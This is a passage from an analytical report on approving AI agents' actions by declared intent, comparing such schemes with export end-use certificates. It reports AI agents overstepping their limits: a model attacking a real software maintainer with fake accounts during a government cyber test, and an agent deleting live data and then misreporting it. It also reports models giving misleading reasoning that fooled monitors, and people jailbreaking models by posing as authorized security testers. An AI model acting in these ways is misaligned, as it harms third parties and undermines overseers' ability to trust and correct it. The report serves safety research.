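|---|---|
| Requested action | Export the customer table |
| Declared goal | Complete the quarterly report |
| Reasoning basis | Inference: the charts need purchase data |
| Confidence that the action is appropriate, from 0 to 1 | 0.92 |
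| Need for human judgment | None |

A program called the enforcement component checks that the declaration is complete and matches the agent's credentials. It signs the declaration and writes it to a log before checking the request against the access policy. If the policy allows the action, the action runs, and the component logs the result and compares the action that ran with the one the agent requested. Because the declaration is logged before anyone knows the outcome, the agent cannot invent a better reason later.

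However, the declared goal has little influence on the decision. Sato criticizes existing systems for treating two agents alike when they request the same action for different purposes. But the policy check's required inputs include the type of reasoning, the confidence score and the need for human judgment, and leave out the goal. A developer could add it, though a fixed rule can do little with a sentence of free text. The final comparison ignores the goal too. It only checks whether the requested action and the action that ran have the same name, so an agent that asks to export the table and then exports it gets a match whatever its reason.

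The confidence score does reach the policy check, but the agent chooses it and the component cannot verify it at the time. Sato's safeguard is a warning based on at least ten declarations:

warning ratio = (refusals + referrals to a human) ÷ declarations with confidence of 0.8 or more

The component issues a warning if the ratio is above 0.4. Eight high-confidence declarations and four refusals, for example, give a ratio of 0.5. The ratio measures how often the approver disagreed with the agent. It is a poor measure of whether the actions were right, because an agent whose false declarations all succeed has a ratio of zero. Sato sensibly forbids granting extra privileges on the confidence score alone.

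Refusals create another problem, because the component must tell a refused agent which fields, if changed, would have led to approval. Sato warns against revealing the policy's thresholds, but the draft's example of such guidance gives the required confidence as "0.75 or above". An agent that entered 0.6 can enter 0.8 next time. Two rejections helped the gunmaker in the Philippine rifle deal similarly. An agent that tries again must explain what has changed, but that explanation is another statement from the agent. The feedback helps an honest agent, which can stop repeating a request that will never succeed.

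The draft has a stronger check at the start of a session. For the class of agents with the strictest rules, a person must use their own credential to authorize the expected outcome of the whole session, and the enforcement component must confirm that the outcome is within the agent's mandate. Because a person has authorized it, the expected outcome deserves more weight than the agent's stated goal. But an outcome such as "a finished quarterly report" still wouldn't specify where the agent may send the customer table.

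### What the signature proves

When an agent causes harm today, investigators have to reconstruct its reasons from logs, and others can dispute their conclusions. Sato argues that a signed declaration solves this: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not."

The signature shows only that the agent submitted these words before the action and that nobody has changed them since. Whether the export was really for the report is still open to dispute. Sato accepts this in a later section, "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", warning that a compromised agent may declare something other than its actual reasoning. General Gueï's signature on the certificate for Côte d'Ivoire was also genuine and also came before the ammunition moved.

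Even the narrow fact depends on who can use the signing key. At the lowest of Sato's three levels, the enforcement component can be a code library running alongside the agent. Sato calls the protection this gives against suppressed entries only "probabilistic". The second level puts the component in a separate process and keeps the key out of the agent's reach, and the third adds secure hardware. An investigator with a log from the lowest level would first have to establish whether the agent could have tampered with it.

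The signed record can still help investigators after something goes wrong, as a false certificate can. If the agent declared that the table was for the quarterly report, and the finished report contains nothing from the table, investigators can pursue the contradiction. They would have to find it themselves, because the automatic comparison covers only the names of actions. "For the quarterly report" also fits almost any use of business data, so it is about as hard to contradict as India's "peaceful purposes".

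AEGIS (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, requires a fuller account from the agent, covering what prompted the action, why it chose that action and what outcome it expects. The approver then compares the expected outcome with the agent's goal and limits. If one limit is that customer data must stay inside the company, the approver should refuse the export, and it could do this by checking the destination in the tool call, without reading the agent's reasons. Without such a limit, the stated purpose of "charts for the quarterly report" fits the goal and will probably pass.

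AEGIS says its approach can detect false claims and make them harder to make, but does not promise to prevent them. Its example is a data theft that a hijacked agent labels "routine telemetry query for SOC triage" (a SOC is a security operations center). The added difficulty is probably small, because a language model can write a plausible reason in seconds and an attacker can dictate one. AEGIS also suggests comparing the request with the agent's past behavior, which is harder to get around. If an agent has never exported customer records before, a request to do so stands out whatever reason the agent gives.

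### Checking an agent against its plan

Microsoft has published code that compares an agent's actions with a plan. Microsoft's *Tutorial 48* describes a four-step cycle: the agent declares its intent, a person or program approves it, the agent acts, and the software verifies what happened. In the code, an intent is a list of planned actions, each with optional limits such as a maximum payment of 1,000, and it has no field for a purpose.

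In the tutorial's example, a payment agent declares that it will read a balance and transfer funds. It reads the balance, then asks to delete an account. The software recognizes that this was not in the plan. What it does next depends on a setting:

| Setting | Response to an unplanned action |
|---|---|
| Soft block (the default) | Lets it proceed, lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert |
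| Hard block | Refuses it |
| Re-declare | Refuses it until the agent files a new plan |

Under the default setting, the account deletion goes ahead. The final report lists the deletion as unplanned and the transfer as missed, but gives the overall state as "completed".

In the customer table example, this design works well if the agent planned only to read regional totals but a malicious web page then led it to attempt an export. Only a hard block would stop the export, because a soft block would send an alert but still let 40,000 customers' details go to the charting site.

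If the export was in the plan from the start and somebody approved that plan, the final report shows no departure. Comparing the agent's actions with the plan can show that the agent did what it said it would do, but a harmful plan followed exactly will always pass. Ukraine's representative on the flight to Côte d'Ivoire could likewise confirm that the ammunition had arrived where the certificate said.

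The scheme therefore depends mainly on the approval step, and Microsoft leaves developers to supply the person or program that decides. Ordinary access rules also provide some protection because they run before the plan check, so a ban on exporting customer data would still apply. The plan can also limit an export to an internal folder, if the developer requires it.

Some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many of these plans just because they want a different approach, so the figures do not show that people spot dangerous plans.

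### Permission that comes from the user

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents shop without having to justify each purchase. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts two documents, called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. It sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model, where the user reads and signs them.

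Under AP2, if the user is present, they sign the exact purchase. The merchant also signs its contents, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if any detail changes) ties the payment to that purchase. If the user will be away, they sign a set of conditions in advance. The agent later signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase meets the conditions. An earlier version of AP2 called the advance document an Intent Mandate, where "intent" meant the user's intent, not the agent's.

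The agent still drafts what the user signs, so a hurried user may approve whatever it wrote. Loose conditions also give the agent wide discretion. A signed set of conditions could in principle serve for several purchases, like the Chadian certificate that did not name an exporter. AP2 forbids an agent to present another set of conditions until a merchant has rejected the previous one. That rule binds the agent, the party most likely to break it, so merchants or payment firms would probably need their own record of used mandates.

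AP2 covers only purchases. If the company built a similar scheme for data transfers, the manager would see a request to send 40,000 customer records to a named website, and could refuse. The agent's stated purpose would add little, because the manager already knows what the report is for and that it needs only regional totals.

*Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, a 2026 workshop paper by Haryanto, extends the idea to finance, medicine and government. An accountable person writes the mandate, which the agent cannot create or change. The agent attaches a justification to each action it proposes. The system applies fixed rules first, and a second language model then considers the action and the justification. That model can turn an approval into a refusal or refer the case to a named person, but it cannot reverse a refusal. This is a good way to use an agent's explanation, because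 a persuasive one cannot get an export approved if the rules forbid it. If the mandate did not cover exports, the request would go to the named person.

### Approval for one exact action

The UT Austin course slides *Authorization you build* teach students to approve "one exact effect" and never a goal. In this action-bound approval, the agent prepares the action without carrying it out, and the program computes a hash of all its details. A person reviews the details and approves that hash. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before the action runs, the program checks that nothing has changed, and afterward it records what happened.

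For the customer table, the person would approve sending a specific file, with specific columns, to a specific address. If the address or even one row changed, the approval would no longer apply. The agent could add "for the quarterly report" to the request, but that would not authorize anything. Germany's licenses for Heckler & Koch did not specify the destination this precisely, since they did not name the permitted Mexican states.

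The slides draw on an accident from July 2025. During a freeze on code changes, an agent on Replit, a programming platform, deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told the user that the data could not be restored. The course teaches that an agent's own report is not evidence and that the program must check the outcome itself.

Exact approval depends on how carefully a person reviews each request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the decline suggests that exact approval works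 best when people are rarely asked for it. The scheme in the Austin slides reduces the number of requests by letting agents read files and make reversible local edits without asking.

### Approvers that judge the action

In auto mode, Claude Code sends many of the agent's actions to a second AI model, the classifier, instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software first removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of its tool calls and the output of its tools. The classifier gets the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic did this so that nothing the agent wrote, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action, could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

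Anthropic also tested a version of the classifier that received the agent's messages and tool output. It was worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorized. This is some evidence that an agent's explanation can make the classifier's decisions worse, although the test added two kinds of material and the longer text may have been part of the problem. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The classifier therefore needed some account of the purpose, and the user's account worked better than the agent's.

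The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine of 52 real overeager ones (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for it. Those were mistakes about authority, the second of the four questions behind a certificate.

In the customer table example, the classifier would receive "Draft the quarterly report" and a command to send 40,000 records to an outside website, but not the agent's stated purpose. Under Anthropic's current published rules, it would probably refuse, because sending sensitive data to outside services is blocked by default. A vague permission would not change that, since the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous. Anthropic designed the classifier to always refuse some kinds of data transfer, so a manager who wanted the export would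 have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Withholding the agent's account could lead the classifier to block a legitimate export. For example, the agent might have found the charting site in the company's own instructions for quarterly reports, and the classifier might have no record of this. Withholding the account also doesn't remove all of the agent's framing, because the agent still writes the command and can name the file "quarterly_report_data".

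OpenAI gives its approver more of the agent's own account. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When an action would exceed those limits, a separate reviewing agent can decide whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their output, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

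Codex has also asked for something close to declared intent. In a copy of its open-source code, *standardize shell description (#3514)* instructs the agent to justify requests for wider permissions in one sentence. A later change, which Cunningham describes in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, kept that justification in the record of the proposed action and stopped the software from repeating it elsewhere in the review. A justification such as "For the quarterly report" could therefore reach this reviewer as one piece of evidence among several. The reviewer might also see the web page that told the agent to steal the table, which Claude Code's classifier would not see. This extra material can expose an attack, but it also gives the attacker a chance to influence the reviewer.

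In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI and refused 90.3% of artificial overeager ones. They warn that a model hiding its intent could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But the models differed even without these approvers, with average success rates of 0.09% for the latest Claude models and 19.03% for the OpenAI model. Auto-review evidently helped a lot, but the comparison cannot show whether it would have done better without reading the agent's messages.

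The approver in Cursor, another coding tool, is a classifier that can gather its own evidence. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command such as "python script.py" reveals little, so the classifier can open the file before deciding whether the action fits the user's request. If the agent had put the customer export in a script, the classifier could read which columns it would send and where. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews.

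### Which schemes are in use

| Design | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed declarations of purpose | Two drafts, with no reported deployments |
| Comparison with a declared plan | Code that anyone can install, with no reported deployments |
| User-signed purchase mandates | Published protocol, with no figures for live purchases |
| Human-written mandates for other work | Workshop paper, with no implementation |
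| Approval for one exact action | Complete design in course material; coding tools use parts of it |
| Automated review without the agent's messages | Starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code |
| Automated review that includes the agent's messages | Available in Codex; in April it accounted for most Codex desktop use inside OpenAI |
| Automated review that can inspect files | Default for new Cursor users |

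The purchase mandates are closer to real use than the drafts. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which is for shopping by agents, has an extension that carries them, so that merchants and platforms can keep them as evidence of the user's consent. PayPal has explained them to developers.

Coding tools already offer approval for single actions, though usually without the expiry times and final checks in the Austin design. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells VS Code users to review a tool's inputs and destination before choosing "Allow Once". In Codex, a user who overrules the reviewer approves one exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it. But OpenAI also lets users approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session. If a manager did that for one harmless export, the agent could later export the customer table without another prompt.

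## How reliable stated purposes have been in AI systems

An agent's stated purpose can mislead an approver in three ways. The agent may misreport its reasons. It may not know them, because a language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, and nothing forces the explanation to match the computation behind the action. Or it may accurately repeat a false purpose that somebody else gave it.

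An outsider can seldom tell whether an agent is misreporting its reasons or doesn't know them. Most experiments therefore measure only the gap between what a model says and what was shown to affect its behavior. An approver needs to know about that gap, though its cause matters to whoever has to fix the model.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't directly observe what produced it, so they often introduce a known influence and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

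*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

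Those models are now old, and other tests from the same year were more encouraging. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cautions that the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

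*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models for contradictions without planting hints. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of pattern on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on only 0.04%.

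The same Claude model left out a planted hint three times in four and almost never contradicted itself on ordinary questions. These results are compatible because the hint test measures how often a model leaves out an influence that is known to be there, while the other test measures how often one kind of bias turns up at all. An approver who worries about rare, harmful requests should give more weight to the hint test, because those are the requests where the agent has something to leave out.

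METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative even from models that fail the hint tests. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but METR found that when a hint took real work to use, models nearly always wrote out how they were using it. This is a reason to trust the reasoning of agents on long tasks, since an agent that has to plan many steps will probably need to write the plan somewhere.

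The approver may not see that reasoning, though. An agent writes its declared intent for someone else to read, and OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex does not receive the hidden reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns the same divergence between reasoning and output in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

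The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar evidence in agents when it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did so about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce misleading output that did not match its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. Models from the same company can differ this much, which is a good reason not to quote a single rate for "AI".

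### An agent that said its target was simulated

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of the research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of its cyber test and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the company's Mythos 5 model did this in nine of its 43 runs.

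In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had tried permitted methods first, but the task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, so it had little or no chance of succeeding within the rules.

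During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If an approver had demanded a declaration of purpose at that point, the model would probably have described its task as an assigned exercise against a simulated target. That declaration would have been wrong on the most important point, because the target was real.

UK AISI published its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), in October, with a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If so, telling it the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

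Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to avoid running out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. In one set of trials, the model continued its task from each version for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet. In the other set, also run from each version, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

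With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attacking did not change. With all 16 facts in the summary, it carried on in all 25 trials. The researchers counted preparing an attack as carrying on. When they then added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still carried on in three of 25 trials.

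The last result is alarming, but an explicit ban did stop the model in 22 trials, whereas accurate information had stopped it in none. The model's correct answers to questions were useless for predicting what it would do.

### Why the timing of the question may matter

Anthropic replayed the same incident and got a different result for the early stages. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13%. When replays started from the middle or end of the attack, it stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in only 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

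AISI's trials started when the malicious code was ready to go, so its results resemble Anthropic's later replays. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of "momentum". If that's right, a question about harm is much more useful before an agent commits to an approach than afterward. But Anthropic also put the concern into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI put facts into a summary, and a model may treat its own earlier thoughts as more binding. Nobody has separated the two explanations.

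### Whether the model believed what it said

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models whether the maintainer was real and collected 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In the most common kind, models argued that the maintainer was a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In another, models took dates in 2026 as a sign that the situation was simulated, although Mythos 5 itself came out in June 2026.

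Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely careless model should have made mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit but cannot confirm it without access to the training data.

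This falls between misreporting a reason and not knowing it. Anthropic found the same pattern in another test, during which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In July 2026 the company had explained that incident and two others by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

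Three findings had changed its view. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the history, were much more likely to identify them as coming from real systems. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which looks more like misreporting than confusion. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

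Another model's stated reasoning in the same group of incidents was more reliable. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. Its stated reason was bad but seems to have been its actual one, so someone reading it could have stopped the attack by correcting the mistake.

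An internal research model stopped its attack immediately after identifying its environment as real, which also looks like a case of words matching actions. But it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

The gap between answers and actions also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. In AISI's replays, six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all of them Anthropic's. The two questions may have produced different results because a model can consider someone real without thinking through the harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with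 attacks contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

### Reasons that misled a monitor

Some monitors, which are programs that look for dangerous behavior, read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested such a monitor on its own past incidents. It caught all of them except the Mythos 5 attack on the software library, which it missed because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

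The noze news article *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, which never sees the agent's explanation, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. This fits the company's earlier finding that its classifier judged overeager actions better without the agent's messages.

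The evidence doesn't justify always ignoring an agent's reasoning, because some of what Opus 4.7 and the research model wrote helped expose them. Reading the reasoning is useful when the agent is candid but harmful when it has talked itself into something. A monitor that reads only one version of the record, with or without the reasoning, can't tell which case it has. Running the check on both versions would at least show where the reasoning changed the verdict.

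### Newer models attack less, for reasons that are unclear

AISI also built 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the incident was a one-off. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked for the main reason it gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
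|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. It might have gone ahead with an easier target or more skill. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model wrote so much that 153 of its 200 runs ended when it ran out of space.

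The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did, and they said that attacking was wrong. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behavior, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

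In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it knew nobody could be hurt, but the attacks were still outside its instructions.

Anthropic's own tests make the improvement look smaller. In its recreation of the software library incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI had found rates of 1% or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models rank the same in both sets of tests, but the rates differ thirtyfold between simulations of similar situations, so neither is a safe estimate for real work.

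A model's statement that its environment is simulated is also weak evidence that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues say OpenAI has reported that a model made such statements in 0.76% of internal traffic from real work. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is being tested. Their results cover only cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

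### False purposes supplied by people

An agent can also report its purpose honestly and be wrong because its user lied. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They used it against roughly 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. If anyone had asked Claude what it was doing, it could have sincerely answered "authorized security testing."

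(The operators had trouble with Claude's statements too. Anthropic said the model often overstated its results to them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work.)

The same claim still worked in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says that the security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups using Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August. The groups often got past the models' safeguards by presenting their work as authorized security testing. One compromised at least 15 organizations while targeting health care in Argentina. CrowdStrike discovered this by reading evidence on the groups' own systems, which all four had left open on the web, rather than by questioning anyone's stated purpose.

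The claim to be a hired security tester works because it is often true. Companies hire testers to attack their systems, and a tester makes the same requests as a criminal, in the same words. The model usually cannot call the target's owner to check.

CrowdStrike's figures show that attackers of quite different skill got past the safeguards of major models by giving the same false purpose, six to nine months after Anthropic had publicized the method. The figures don't measure how often users lie to models, because CrowdStrike studied groups that were already attacking people.

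### Checking who is asking

AI companies have responded partly by asking users for more than a stated purpose. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which started in February 2026, individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model can seek an invitation. Verified users still have to follow OpenAI's rules on misuse.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, its most capable security model, only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive security work. Members get the model without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the version on general sale, so Anthropic relies heavily on having chosen the right members.

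Identity is better evidence than a stated purpose because it is harder and riskier to fake. A criminal can easily type "authorized test", but needs a stolen or invented identity to pass an identity check and risks losing access if the company notices. The company can also look at the applicant's history, and it knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

But a verified security researcher can still attack a system without permission. To rule that out, the company would need the system's owner to confirm which machines may be tested and when. Testers normally have a contract that says this, but checking it for every job would be slow and would require clients to reveal which systems they were worried about. Identity checks also don't stop a model from going beyond what an honest user asked for, as Mythos 5 did with AISI, which was about as well-verified a user as a company could hope for.

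An access program also cannot cover models that people run for themselves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight DeepSeek model and use it without telling the developer who they are. The groups that CrowdStrike studied used both kinds of model, so stricter checks on Claude might have pushed some of their work onto DeepSeek instead of stopping it.

### Crawlers that announce themselves

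Web crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically, have identified themselves for three decades and are the longest-running example of software that declares its identity and purpose. A crawler sends its name with each request, and a site can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may read which pages. Some companies use separate names for separate purposes. OpenAI, for example, has one for collecting training data, one for its search index and one for fetching a page that a user has asked about.

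Nothing forces a crawler to give its real name or obey a website's robots.txt file. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, a 2025 study from Duke University, tested compliance by changing the rules on the university's websites over 40 days and monitoring more than 130 crawlers that identified themselves. The crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, estimated that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024.

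Both figures leave out crawlers that nobody recognized. A crawler that passes for a person using a browser is not counted as breaking the rules, so measured compliance is probably too high.

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of this kind of disguise. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and barred all crawlers from them. It then asked Perplexity questions about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the site then got visits from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated that these disguised requests numbered three to six million a day across its network, and declared ones 20 to 25 million. ChatGPT stopped crawling when it met the same restrictions.

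Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not crawling, and that an assistant acting for a person should have the same access as that person. Server logs could settle whose traffic it was, but they couldn't resolve the second dispute, which is about what the declaration means, much like the one over India's "peaceful" explosion. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, and Perplexity both had a commercial interest in the answer.

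Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and started blocking the disguised traffic. Until then, a site that barred Perplexity by name blocked only the visits in which Perplexity identified itself. Some operators, including OpenAI for its browsing agent, now sign their requests cryptographically, which prevents others from impersonating them. A website still can't tell from the signature what the operator will do with the page.

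## What the export record predicts for approving AI agents by declared intent

A signed web request has the same weakness as a stamped end-use certificate. Export control and AI approval are similar enough that the export record suggests how approval by declared intent will go wrong, but their differences affect which lessons apply to AI agents.

### Matching the two systems

| Export control | AI approval | Where the match is loose |
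|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Agent | A buyer wants the goods for itself, while an agent usually works for a user and keeps nothing |
| Broker | Software between the user and the tool, such as a coordinating agent | A broker earns a fee and usually knows what it is passing on, while software can pass on a false claim with no stake in it |
| License | Permission to act | A license may cover months of shipments, while a permission can cover a single command |
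| Diversion | Use beyond the approved task | Somebody usually gains from diversion, while an agent can go too far without anyone gaining |

The comparison between buyer and agent is the loosest. In the pressure gauge example, the user is more like the factory, and the agent is more like a clerk who fills in its forms. The clerk may misunderstand the order even if the factory is honest.

An AI approver can often read the user's instruction directly, which a licensing officer can seldom do. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) builds on this by separating what the user wrote, how the software interprets it, and the part of that interpretation that the company's rules allow. The approver checks each action against a record of only the last part, and doesn't need the agent's own account of its purpose. But the design depends on the user being honest, and the hackers who posed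 as security testers lied about their purpose.

The export record also shows much more about deliberate deception than about honest error, since most of the cases became public because somebody had deceived an authority for money or weapons. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user would approve in trying to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Of these, only planted instructions closely resemble a forged certificate. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice.

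The schemes that ask agents to declare their intent have no reported deployments, so the five predictions below cannot yet be checked against deployment data. Each comes with a result that would disprove it.

### Better forms will mainly stop careless errors

The gunmaker in the Philippine rifle deal corrected its application twice, but the corrections made the deal no more believable. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) similarly rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, and expect them to work on their own only against people of low to moderate sophistication. They also give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, but a high rating to site visits.

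A longer declaration should help whoever approves an AI agent's actions in the same limited way. Suppose an agent must name the database it wants to change and say whether anyone else uses it. If it has mistaken a shared database for a test copy, it may discover the error when it looks up the answer. But if it is following a planted instruction, it can enter whatever the attacker supplied.

Researchers could test the prediction that a longer form for declaring intent reduces mistakes by a larger share than it reduces successful attacks. They would give agents a mix of confusing tasks and planted attacks, once with a short form and once with a long one.

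### Statements will drift toward whatever gets approved

Heckler & Koch's staff knew which Mexican states worried Germany's foreign ministry, and the certificates left those states out. An agent can learn much faster what an approver will accept, because in many schemes refusals come with reasons, as Sato's draft requires. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex also gives a reason when it refuses, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then finds an acceptable solution more than half the time.

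Many of those solutions are probably safer actions, which is what the feedback is for. But an approver that relies on descriptions can't easily tell a safer action from a better description of the same action. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. OpenAI therefore monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and ends a run after repeated refusals. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

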